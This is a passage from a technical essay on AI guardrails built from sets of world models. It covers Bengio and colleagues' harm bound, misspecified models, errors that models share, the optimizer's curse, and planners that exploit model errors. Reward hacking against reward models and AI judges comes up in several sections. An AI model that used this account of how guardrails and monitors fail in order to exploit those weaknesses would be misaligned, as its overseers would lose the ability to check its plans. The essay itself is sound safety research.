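Wyeth and colleagues concede that the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify. They suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture, or for parts of a single mind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents that are part of the universe they predict, and defines another large class with a different kind of oracle. These results show that a planner's class can include worlds that contain planners like itself. But they apply to planners with unlimited computing power, so they don't help anyone who has to build a model set and run it.

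Having the true world in the set also doesn't ensure that a planner learns which world it is in. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesians playing matching pennies without knowing the game. One repeatedly shows heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. The second player wins a third of the rounds and could win them all by showing the opposite of the first player's pattern. But its prior gives a high probability to worlds where any departure from "always heads" leads to zero reward forever, so it never tries anything else and never finds out. A planner can learn with *Thompson sampling*, which draws a model at random from the posterior, follows that model's best plan for a while and then draws again. This works because the planner keeps trying things, including things that might do permanent damage.

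If a worst-case planner considers every computable world, the lowest future value of every plan is 0, no matter how much data the planner has. For any history so far, some program reproduces it exactly and then gives zero reward forever, whatever the planner does. To get a useful guarantee, the planner has to drop some models that are still consistent with the data.

### A bound on harm from the likelier models

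Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the posterior to decide which models to drop. Like LawZero's planned guardrail, theirs blocks actions whose estimated risk is too high. Averaging the models' estimates could hide a danger that only the true model predicts, so the guardrail uses the highest estimate among the models that are still plausible.

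To choose these models, it lists all of them in order of posterior weight, w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ and so on. It keeps the n-th model if

wₙ ≥ α(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With a small α, the guardrail keeps many models and is cautious. With α = 1, it keeps only the top one.

Let P₀ be the prior weight of the true world, and let δ be the probability of failure that the designers will accept. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δP₀, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of any action the guardrail considers never exceeds the highest risk that any remaining model predicts for it. The observations need not be independent, so the agent's own choices may affect what it sees.

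The proof follows the weight of the true world over time. Let Pₜ be this weight after t observations, and let Wₜ = 1/Pₜ. Suppose the next observation is z. Write μ(z) for its true probability and m(z) for the average of the probabilities that the models give it, using their current weights. Bayes' rule multiplies Pₜ by μ(z)/m(z), and therefore multiplies Wₜ by m(z)/μ(z). The expected value of this factor in the true world is the sum of

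μ(z) × m(z)/μ(z) = m(z)

over all observations that can occur. Since m is a probability distribution, the sum is at most 1. So W may rise or fall, but it never rises on average. A process with this property is called a *supermartingale*.

Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a one-in-twenty chance of ever rising twentyfold, one could make an expected profit by buying the share and waiting. Ville's inequality makes this precise. The probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. W starts at 1/P₀, so with λ = 1/(δP₀), the probability that the true world's weight ever falls to δP₀ or below is at most δ. Otherwise, the weight always stays above α. The weights of all models sum to 1, so the guardrail keeps any model whose weight is at least α,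 and the true world stays in the set. The rest of the proof is the same one-line argument as for the original guarantee.

The proof needs a positive prior P₀ on the truth because it starts with the value 1/P₀. If P₀ is 0, this value is infinite and Ville's inequality gives no bound. The weight on the truth also stays 0 whatever the data are, because Bayes' rule only multiplies it repeatedly. No positive α can be smaller than δP₀, which is also 0.

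A tiny prior is also a problem, because it can make the guardrail too cautious. Under the prior that favours short programs, a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301). The theorem then requires an even smaller α, so the guardrail may keep a vast number of strange models, some of which are likely to predict harm from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among their open questions. They also hope for bounds based on partial explanations, which would not need a single correct model of everything.

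More data don't always help, even when the true world is in the set. Suppose the true world gives the first observation a probability of 5%, its only rival gives it 100%, and the two agree about everything afterwards. If they start with equal weights and the observation occurs, the true world's weight falls from 50% to 4.8% and stays there. Bengio and colleagues use a similar example to show that their limit on how far the weight can fall is essentially the best possible.

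When the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and no two models are identical, the posterior weight of the true world tends to 1. Eventually the bound requires only the model with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted risk. But the theorem doesn't establish how much data this takes.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features, and its average payout is the number of its features that are on a hidden list. Each payout also includes random noise. The agent can see the features but not the list, and it starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists. It favours arms that it expects to pay well, but this conflicts with its safety because the machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set at about the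 average payout one would expect from the best arm. An episode ends after 25 steps, or earlier if the machine explodes.

At each step, the guardrail blocks every arm whose estimated risk of an explosion is above a fixed limit. The results, averaged over 10,000 episodes, depended strongly on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked few arms and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior average, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more.

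For comparison, another guardrail used the true list. It prevented almost all explosions when the limit was low enough, but not when the limit was 0.1. This is expected, since 25 steps with a risk of 0.1 each give a 93% chance of an explosion.

In a separate test without a guardrail, the agent picked arms at random and explosions didn't end the episode. For larger values of α, the bound was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but the true list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the guaranteed frequency is zero or less for any α above about 0.001. For arms with a true risk of one half, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low, and the good overall record came from less dangerous arms. An average over all arms is therefore a poor measure of a guardrail meant to stop the dangerous ones.

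The agent considered 1,024 lists, which always included the true one, and it knew the correct formula for the payouts. The experiment therefore measures how much the agent loses by being cautious when the true world is among its models. It provides no evidence about a guardrail whose models leave out the true world.

### When the truth is not in the set

Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can happen when the true world is not among the models. A coin is fair, but the only two models give heads a probability of p and 1 − p, where p is above one half. The posterior never settles. It keeps swinging between the two models forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty about each in turn.

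If p = 0.9 and the two models start with equal weights, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the heads model by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. When heads is three ahead, the odds are 729 to 1. With α = 0.01, the guardrail then keeps only the heads model and puts the risk of losing a bet on heads at 0.1, although the true risk is 0.5. When tails is three ahead, it underestimates the risk of a bet on tails in the same way. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, one side is at least three ahead about three times in four.

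Before the first toss, the guardrail used both models and bounded the risk of either bet at 0.9. This bound was true because, for either bet, one of the two models overestimates the risk. The data removed this one-sided coverage. A planner looking for a safe bet will then pick the side that is ahead, and the bound on that bet is false.

Bengio and colleagues note that when observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution. Usually one model is closest, and the posterior settles on it. The fair coin is equally far from both models, so the posterior keeps swinging between them. Closeness is measured against the distribution that produced the data, and a model can fit that distribution almost perfectly while being wrong about what happens later.

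For example, suppose that four models of a pump give it a constant failure probability per cycle of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, respectively. The models start with equal weights, and the guardrail uses α = 0.01. If one of the four were true, the theorem would guarantee the bound with a probability of about 96%. The table below shows the weights after different numbers of cycles without a failure.

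| Failure rate in the model | Weight at the start | Weight after 100 safe cycles | Weight after 1,000 safe cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 25% | 43.8% | 71.1% |
| 0.001 | 25% | 40.0% | 28.9% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 16.2% | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 0.001% | practically 0 |
| **Bound on the risk of the next cycle** | **0.1** | **0.01** | **0.001** |

The real pump has a seal that thins with every cycle. The pump doesn't fail while any of the seal is left, but after 1,000 cycles the seal is gone, and the pump then has a 0.5 chance of failing in each cycle. By then the guardrail has dropped the two highest failure rates, so it puts the risk of the next cycle at no more than 0.001. Every safe cycle wore down the seal and also shifted weight towards the models with the lowest failure rates.

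A smaller α would not have made the guarantee hold, because the bound would be 0.1 even with all four models in the set. Replacing the maximum with an honest posterior average would not help either, since it would put the risk at 0.00036. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues accept that an honest predictor can make this kind of error if its models are misspecified, its data insufficient or its prior bad. Their safety argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power.

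The monitor that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, which compares observations with the model while the system runs, would not raise an alarm in time. A pump with a failure rate of 0.0001 per cycle has a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 cycles, so nothing looks wrong until the seal has failed. A sensor on the seal could give a warning, but someone would first have to think of measuring the seal's condition.

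Engineers know about wear and would include it. Suppose they add a fifth model, with the same prior weight as the others, in which the seal lasts exactly 1,000 cycles. This model predicts the first 1,000 safe cycles with certainty, so after them it has 44% of the posterior weight, and the bound rises to the correct value of 0.5. The theorem allows such a model because it doesn't require a constant failure rate. But the engineers could not have learned from the data that they needed this model, because for the first 1,000 cycles the pump behaves exactly like one that never fails.

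## When every model is wrong in the same direction

The four pump models with constant failure rates all left out the same danger, the worn seal. Taking the minimum over several models protects a planner against errors found in only some of them, but not against an error they all share.

### Shared error and own error

For any plan π, we can write the value that model i predicts as

V(π, νᵢ) = V(π, μ) + s(π) + eᵢ(π).

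Here V(π, μ) is the true value, s(π) is the *shared error*, which all the models have in common, and eᵢ(π) is model i's own error. To define the split, we treat the models as products of some process, such as several teams each building a model from the same records. The shared error is then the average error over all the models this process could produce, and the own errors average zero over those same models.

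With only a few models, one can use their average error as the shared error instead. In the earlier table, the two models overestimate plan C by 0.8 and 0.7, so the shared error is 0.75 and the models' own errors are only 0.05 and −0.05. For plan B, the errors are 0.3 and −0.4, so they are almost entirely the models' own.

The true value and the shared error are the same for every model, so the minimum acts only on the own errors:

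guaranteed value = V(π, μ) + s(π) + the lowest eᵢ(π).

The optimism gap is therefore the shared error plus the lowest own error. Suppose there are five models whose own errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The lowest of the five errors is −1.16 on average. If there is no shared error, the guarantee is false only when all five own errors are positive, which happens with probability 1 in 32. If the shared error is +2, taking the minimum still lowers the estimate by 1.16 on average, but the estimate remains 0.84 too high on average and the guarantee is false 89% of the time.

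The next table compares three plans with the same true value, each judged by five such models.

| Plan | True value | Shared error | Standard deviation of own errors | Average guaranteed value | Average optimism gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3.84 | −1.16 |
| E | 5 | +2 | 1 | 5.84 | 0.84 |
| F | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1.51 | −3.49 |

Taking the minimum over the models lowers plan F's score by 3.49 because the models disagree about F, even though they are right about it on average. It lowers plan E's score by only 1.16, because the models agree more closely about E, although they are wrong about it. On these averages, a worst-case planner prefers E to D as long as E's true value is above 3.

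Comparing the models with one another doesn't reveal an error they all share. Subtracting one prediction from another cancels the shared error and leaves only the difference between the models' individual errors, eᵢ − eⱼ. Detecting the shared error requires comparing predictions with the real world.

### Why more models may not help

The minimum falls further with more models. The lowest own error averages about −2 for 27 independent models and −2.5 for 100. A large enough set therefore makes the guarantee for plan E true on average, but it lowers the guarantee for plan D just as much. With 100 models, the guaranteed value averages 2.5 for D and 4.5 for E, so the planner still prefers E.

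These figures also assume that each new model adds an independent error. Suppose instead that all the models come from one laboratory, and that 80% of the variance in their own errors comes from the laboratory's data and methods, which affect all its models equally. Within this set, that part of the error is also shared, so taking the minimum acts only on the rest, which has 20% of the variance and a standard deviation of 0.45. Five such models lower the estimate by 0.52 on average. A hundred lower it by 1.12, which is less than five independent models do.

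### Where shared errors come from

One reason models can be wrong in the same direction is that they share training data. If a video game's training levels always have the coin at the right-hand end, an agent may learn to go right instead of to collect coins. In an online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, a defender of Bayesian methods gave this as an example of a pattern that fits the training data but fails elsewhere. A critic replied that models drawn from a posterior would contain the same false patterns as an ordinary ensemble if both started from the same prior. The defender had already conceded that ensembles don't seem to help much in practice.

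Training data can also pass errors from one kind of model to another. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that two AI weather models had a weaker form of a day–night error pattern seen in a physics-based model. They suggest that the AI models may have inherited it from their training data, reconstructed weather records that depend on physics-based models.

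Models can also share an error because they share a training objective. A model that minimises mean squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, so it will understate extremes even if its design and data are good.

Models can also leave out the same variable, as with the pump's seal, or make the same simplification, as when both models of the two-state machine kept p fixed. Even designers who have never met can build such models, since they may have read the same textbooks. RealClimate (2018), a site run by climate scientists, points out that two models can be independent in formulation, history and use but still rest on the same false assumption. A result they share may then reflect only that assumption.

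The size of these errors in practice has to be measured. Researchers have measured it for computer programs, language models and climate models, but without a planner searching for plans that the models overrate.

### Programs written separately

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, a given pair of versions fails together on only one input in a million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the failures are independent.

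Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

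The programs were very reliable, and 23 of them were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from California failed 936 times, including on all 323 inputs where one program from Virginia failed. If these two programs' failures had been independent, they would probably never have coincided.

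About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as 0. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification.

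This is good evidence that people working separately make mistakes in the same places, and people who build world models probably do too. But Knight and Leveson counted any two failures on the same input, even if the outputs differed. For a worst-case planner, two errors in opposite directions are harmless, because one of the two estimates is then too low. The experiment also used short programs on a single problem, and Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to others.

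In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Of these programs, 27 never failed on the million inputs. Even so, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115.

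Most of the failing programs made the same mistake. They had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains the points. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger when they form a triangle with an obtuse angle. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of those 121 pairs, the programs came from different agent systems, so switching systems often did not change which inputs failed.

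Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. According to Shape of Code, people often suspect that a shared specification causes shared mistakes, but there is no known published study that tests this. If it does, several teams that build world models from the same description of the problem could also share errors.

### Language models

AI systems may soon write many of the world models in a set, or serve as world models themselves, so it matters whether systems from different companies make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another.

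| Leaderboard | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (349 models) | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (71 models) | 60% | 33% |

This is closer to shared error than the count of coinciding program failures, because the models make the same mistake, not just some mistake on the same question. But the random baseline understates how often models would agree by chance, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Multiple-choice answers also don't assign values to plans, so the figures don't show whether models tend to overestimate the same ones.

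Common origin explains part of the agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher between models from the same company and 8 points higher between models with the same architecture. On HELM, it was only 2 points higher between models from the same company, but it rose by about 5 points with each standard deviation increase in a model's accuracy. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

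More accurate models therefore tend to make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. Errors in the answer keys could explain part of this. If a key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake.

Shared errors also make one model less reliable at checking another. Kim and colleagues used some of the models to grade the rest. Each grader overrated the models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones.

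In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested failed on the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others, 36 of them did.

### Climate and weather models

Climate scientists have measured shared error in models that are much closer to world models. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared 24 models' simulations of the climate from 1979 to 1999 with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall, wind and cloud cover. For each quantity, they averaged the models' errors at each location to map the shared error. For winter rainfall in one of the comparisons, even the model least like the others had an error map that correlated at 0.52 with this average map.

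They then asked how many independent models would carry as much information as the 24. One of their two methods takes the table of correlations between all the models' error maps and divides n², where n is the number of models, by the sum of the squared entries. This gives n if no two models' errors are correlated and 1 if all the models make identical errors. If every pair of models has a correlation of r, the result is

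n / (1 + (n − 1)r²),

which never exceeds 1/r². With a correlation of 0.5, for example, 24 models count as 3.6, and no number of models can count as more than 4.

By this method, the 24 models counted as three or four. When Pennell and Reichler removed the shared map from each model's errors, the number rose to 7.5, or 9 by their other method. They estimated that a 25th model would add 1 to 1.5% more information, compared with about 4% if the models were independent.

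Models from the same research centre had especially similar errors. Brands also found shared error patterns among models with similar atmospheric components (*Common error patterns in the regional atmospheric circulation*). But when Pennell and Reichler dropped six models that had a close relative in the set, the effective number of models changed by less than 10%, so near-duplicates did not account for most of the similarity.

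These errors concern the recent average climate, and models can be better or worse at predicting change. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) review how well models reproduce the trends of recent decades in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*. Most models correctly reproduce the rise in global mean temperature and the growing number of marine heatwaves. But the temperature difference across the tropical Pacific weakens in most simulations, while observations show that it has strengthened. Models also underestimate how quickly the Earth's energy imbalance (the energy it absorbs minus the energy it gives off) has grown since 2001.

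Simpson and colleagues note that, besides flaws in the models, a mismatch can come from natural variability, faulty observations or errors in the greenhouse gas and aerosol records that scientists feed into the models. An error in those records would affect every model that uses them.

A worst-case guarantee can still hold when models share a strong error. Most simulations got the sign of the Pacific trend wrong, but a few did not, and one-sided coverage needs only one model that is pessimistic enough. A worst-case planner needs to know how often the truth lies outside the whole range of predictions.

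Wessel and colleagues measured this for heat records over land in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it was above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39 to 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble. In London on 19 July 2022, for example, every ensemble forecast from three and a half days earlier was too cool, so anyone who prepared for the hottest one would have prepared for too little heat.

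These percentages apply only to days that turned out to break records, and even a good ensemble will miss more often on such days than on ordinary ones. But the physics-based ensemble also gave records too low a probability in general. About one and a half times as many records occurred as it predicted three days ahead.

### Can engineers make the errors different?

Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers look for causes that could make several redundant parts fail together and change the design to remove those causes, instead of relying on chance to make the parts fail differently. They suggested that software might need similar techniques, and did not conclude that diversity is useless.

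Weather forecasting provides some of the best evidence that this can work. Earlier studies found that AI weather models underestimated record heat, and Wessel and colleagues attribute much of this to training on mean squared error. The two newer AI systems they tested predict a range of outcomes instead of an average. Only 9 to 21% of heat records exceeded all of these systems' forecasts, and the systems predicted slightly more records than occurred. Statistically correcting the physics-based ensemble cut its misses to between 9 and 16%, although it then predicted too many records.

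Weather forecasters can find and correct such errors because they see each day what the weather did. Simpson and colleagues contrast this with climate prediction, where it can take decades to collect enough observations to check a trend. A planner proposing something new may have no comparable record.

Differences in how developers make language models also seem to matter. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of models' repeated answers to difficult science questions. When at least one of the two answers was wrong, both models gave the same wrong answer between 2.1% and 46.5% of the time across four example pairs. Choosing models carefully could therefore avoid much of the overlap, at least on questions like these.

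The coding agents' programs were more reliable in combination, even though they shared faults. Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three. Single programs failed 387 times on average and groups 131 times, and 68% of the groups never failed. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group 419 times. Voting removed nearly all of the worst program's own failures, but a group in which two programs made the common circle mistake still failed on the same 419 inputs.

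A worst-case planner needs less diversity than a vote, because the minimum of several estimates is low enough if just one of them isn't too high, while a vote among three programs needs two to be correct. Since 27 of the 48 programs never failed, about 92% of the groups of three contain at least one program that was right on all million inputs. If world models were like these programs, a small set would usually include one that doesn't overestimate a randomly chosen plan.

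Showing that a set is diverse enough for a strong guarantee is much harder. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. For example, showing with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a joint failure. The test runs would also have to resemble the plans the planner eventually chooses.

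## Whether the search for good plans finds the shared errors

If a planner picked its plan at random, it would rarely hit one of a few plans that all its models overrate. But it looks for the highest guaranteed value, and a shared error raises that value just as much as real merit does. The argument that a capable planner is drawn to overrated plans has four premises:

1. Some of the available plans have a positive optimism gap.
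2. Some of these have a higher guaranteed value than every plan whose guarantee is true.
3. The planner's search reaches them.
4. Their true outcomes are bad enough to matter.

Errors that the models share don't always lead to a worse choice of plan. The models may overrate plans that no search ever finds, or a search may find an overrated plan that is still the best one available.

### Plans that the models overrate

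Some model sets overrate no plans. For example, a ball of models with a fail state can be so pessimistic that every plan does better than its guarantee. With finitely many models, avoiding overrated plans requires a single mixture of the models that overestimates no plan. Such a mixture is hard to find when the planner has many plans to choose from.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a related result about rankings. If the planner can slightly vary the probability of each action in any direction, a model puts some pair of plans in the wrong order unless it ranks all plans correctly or gives them all the same value. When a small change to a plan raises its predicted value and lowers its true value, the model ranks the original and changed plans in the wrong order. If no such change exists, the two values always rise together, and the paper shows that the two rankings are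 then identical. The result also holds among plans that are all close to the best.

The theorem covers one model at a time. It extends to the guaranteed value over a finite set of models because a single model gives the minimum throughout some region of plans. The theorem applies to that model there, unless that model is one of the two exceptions.

A model can put two plans in the wrong order without overrating either, though. If it underestimates every plan, all its guarantees are still true. The mistakes can also be tiny. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a model stays within a total variation distance of 0.001 of the true world at every step. With γ = 0.9, the paper's bound implies that the model can't reverse two plans if both the true and the predicted difference are above 0.09, out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 9.0 out of 100, which is ten times as large a share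 of the maximum. The further ahead a planner looks, the more the same small errors can raise a plan's predicted value.

### The optimizer's curse

An overrated plan does no harm if the planner prefers a sound one. Whether the planner does so depends on how much the plans differ in true value, how large the errors are and how many plans there are.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this for decisions in general. In their simplest case, three options are all worth exactly 0, and the estimate of each has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, if the true values are 1 apart,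 the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time. If they are 3 apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

The same calculation works for guaranteed values. Suppose that true value and shared error are independent and normal across the available plans, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ignore the models' own errors for now. The guaranteed value is the sum of the two, so its standard deviation is 1.41, and the highest of 1,000 such sums averages 4.58. Because the two parts have the same distribution and the planner sees only their sum, each contributes half of that on average, or 2.29. Each part's average contribution is 1.09 when the planner picks the highest of 10 sums and 3.44 when it picks the highest of 1,000,000.

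The optimism gap therefore grows as the planner searches through more plans, but the true value of the chosen plan rises by the same amount. The false guarantee can still do harm if people use it to decide whether to act at all. Someone who requires a value of at least 3 would approve the best-looking of 1,000 plans because its guaranteed value is 4.58, although its true value is only 2.29.

Taking the minimum over several models can offset the effect of a small search. With five models whose own errors are independent and also have a standard deviation of 1, the guarantee is on average 1.16 too low for a random plan. It is about 0.2 too high for the best-looking of 10 plans, 1.7 too high for the best of 1,000, and 3.1 too high for the best of 1,000,000. If the models had only their own errors and no shared error, the guarantee would still be about right on average after a search through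 1,000 plans.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general limit for a similar case, in which several AI judges score K candidate answers and a system picks the answer with the highest average score. Apart from a constant offset, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v log K), where v bounds the spread of the error in the average score. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises this limit by only 41%. The proof assumes that extreme errors are at least as rare as in a normal distribution.

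Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that shrinks each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the example without own errors, halving every guaranteed value would remove the average gap. But it would leave the order of the plans unchanged, so the planner would carry out the same plan, with a more accurate value attached. The choice changes only if some plans' values are reduced by a larger proportion than others.

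The right discount also depends on how large the shared errors are, and finding that out requires an outside measurement. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in this measurement cannot be told apart from an error that all the judges share. They suggest comparing two outside measurements that go wrong for unrelated reasons, such as an exact test and a separate judge, because the noise then cancels on average.

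### Heavy tails and hidden dangers

The improving outcome in the normal example depends on the shape of the errors. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that the true values are normal, as before, but the shared error is X − 1.5, where X exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. This error has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.87, which is smaller than the normal error's.

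| Plans searched | Normal error: average gap | Normal error: average true value | Heavy-tailed error: average gap | Heavy-tailed error: average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 12 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 134 | 0.04 |

With ten plans, normal and heavy-tailed errors lead to nearly the same result, but with a million, a planner facing heavy-tailed errors gains almost nothing from the search. A plan with a guaranteed value of 8 could have a true value of 4 and an error of 4, or a true value of 0 and an error of 8. If true values and errors are both normal, the first combination is about nine million times as likely as the second, so a plan with a very high guaranteed value is probably good as well as overrated. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the second is over 300 times as likely as the first, so a very high guaranteed value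 mostly indicates an enormous error, and the plan is about as good as any other.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in general in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider the average true value of all options that score above a threshold, and let the threshold rise. If error and true value are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, this average falls back to the average over all options. If they are independent and the error has a light enough tail, this average grows without limit, as long as true values have no upper bound.

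Taking the minimum is very effective against heavy tails in the models' own errors. If five models have independent errors of this kind, all five errors exceed x with probability 1/x¹⁵, which is negligible for large x. But taking the minimum does nothing about a heavy tail in the error the models share.

It is unclear how common heavy tails are. Kwa and colleagues examined two *reward models*, which predict how people would rate a chatbot's answer. The scores looked roughly normally distributed in most tests, including one on 16,000 chatbot-written texts, but one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring texts found no extreme scores. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, although the study examined only two models and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

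Yet researchers had already found in 2023 that training a chatbot hard against a reward model eventually makes its answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because the errors depend on the true value. In the normal example, suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with the true value, as might happen if the models leave out dangers. The best-looking of 1,000 plans then has an average true value of −0.4, worse than a random plan, and an average gap of 5.6, even though no tail is heavy. With normal distributions, searching makes the outcome worse whenever the error rises, on average, by more than one unit for each unit that the true value falls.

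For the fourth premise, this kind of dependence matters more than heavy tails. If errors are heavy-tailed but independent, the planner does no better than choosing at random, and in many situations a random plan achieves little and harms nobody. A disaster requires the models to be especially wrong about disastrous plans. Omitting a danger makes them wrong in this way, because the plans that run into it lose the most value and the models ignore all of that loss.

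If values are probabilities of a harmless run, they lie between 0 and 1 and can't have heavy tails. The planner's safety then depends on which plans get the highest guaranteed values. Suppose 100 plans out of a million get a guaranteed value of 0.99 because they really are that safe, and 1,000 others get it because every model leaves out the same danger. A planner that picks one of these 1,100 at random picks an unsafe one ten times out of eleven.

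### What happens when a planner searches longer

A search changes which plans a model is used to evaluate. *Skill-JEPA* (2026), which studies planning with learned world models, derives a bound for the first candidates that a planner draws. The model's one-step prediction error on these candidates is at most its error on the training data plus a penalty that grows with the difference between the candidate and training distributions. The bound no longer applies directly once the planner starts to concentrate on the best-scoring candidates.

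Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured what happens from then on. They used publicly released world models that other researchers had trained on camera images. In a task called Wall, an agent has to go through a door from one room to another. The planner tries 300 action sequences in the model, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end closest to the goal, draws 300 new sequences similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in the simulator after every round.

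The plan reached the goal in 56% of the 148 problems after 11 rounds, but in only 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the model predicted better and better outcomes for the plan. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the plan from at least one round had solved. On average, 85% of a predicted difference between two candidates appeared in the simulator after 10 rounds, but only 44% did after 20 rounds, so by then the planner was choosing mostly on the basis of errors in the predictions.

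The cause was a mistake in the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving one. The model learned from both, so it underestimated how far actions would move the agent. The planner then found plans with oversized actions that worked only because of this error. The model's accuracy on held-out data had looked normal. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model with corrected positions, the final plan succeeded in 82% of the problems.

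They also tried an ensemble of five predictors, the released one and four that they retrained, and penalised plans on which the five disagreed. This raised success from 39% to 61%, about half the gain from correcting the data. The four new predictors probably learned from the same faulty positions, which would explain why the ensemble didn't do better. Penalising disagreement isn't quite the same as taking the minimum, but neither protects against an error that all the predictors share.

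A longer search didn't always do damage. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, and in two of those on none. The third premise is therefore often, but not always, true of current learned models, and checking it requires carrying out the plans. Scores computed from the model's own predictions were little better than guessing at distinguishing plans that failed from plans that worked.

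Failure in these tasks also meant only that the agent had to try again. When it could look at the result and make a second plan, searching for only 10 rounds each time, it solved 88% of the Wall problems. A second plan doesn't help if the first one does permanent damage.

Researchers have more experience with ensembles of reward models, which Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. tested in 2023. According to Afrin and Shihab's summary, ensembles often reduced the damage from optimising too hard, particularly when the members already differed before the last stage of training. But the members all shared some faults, and the optimised systems still exploited those.

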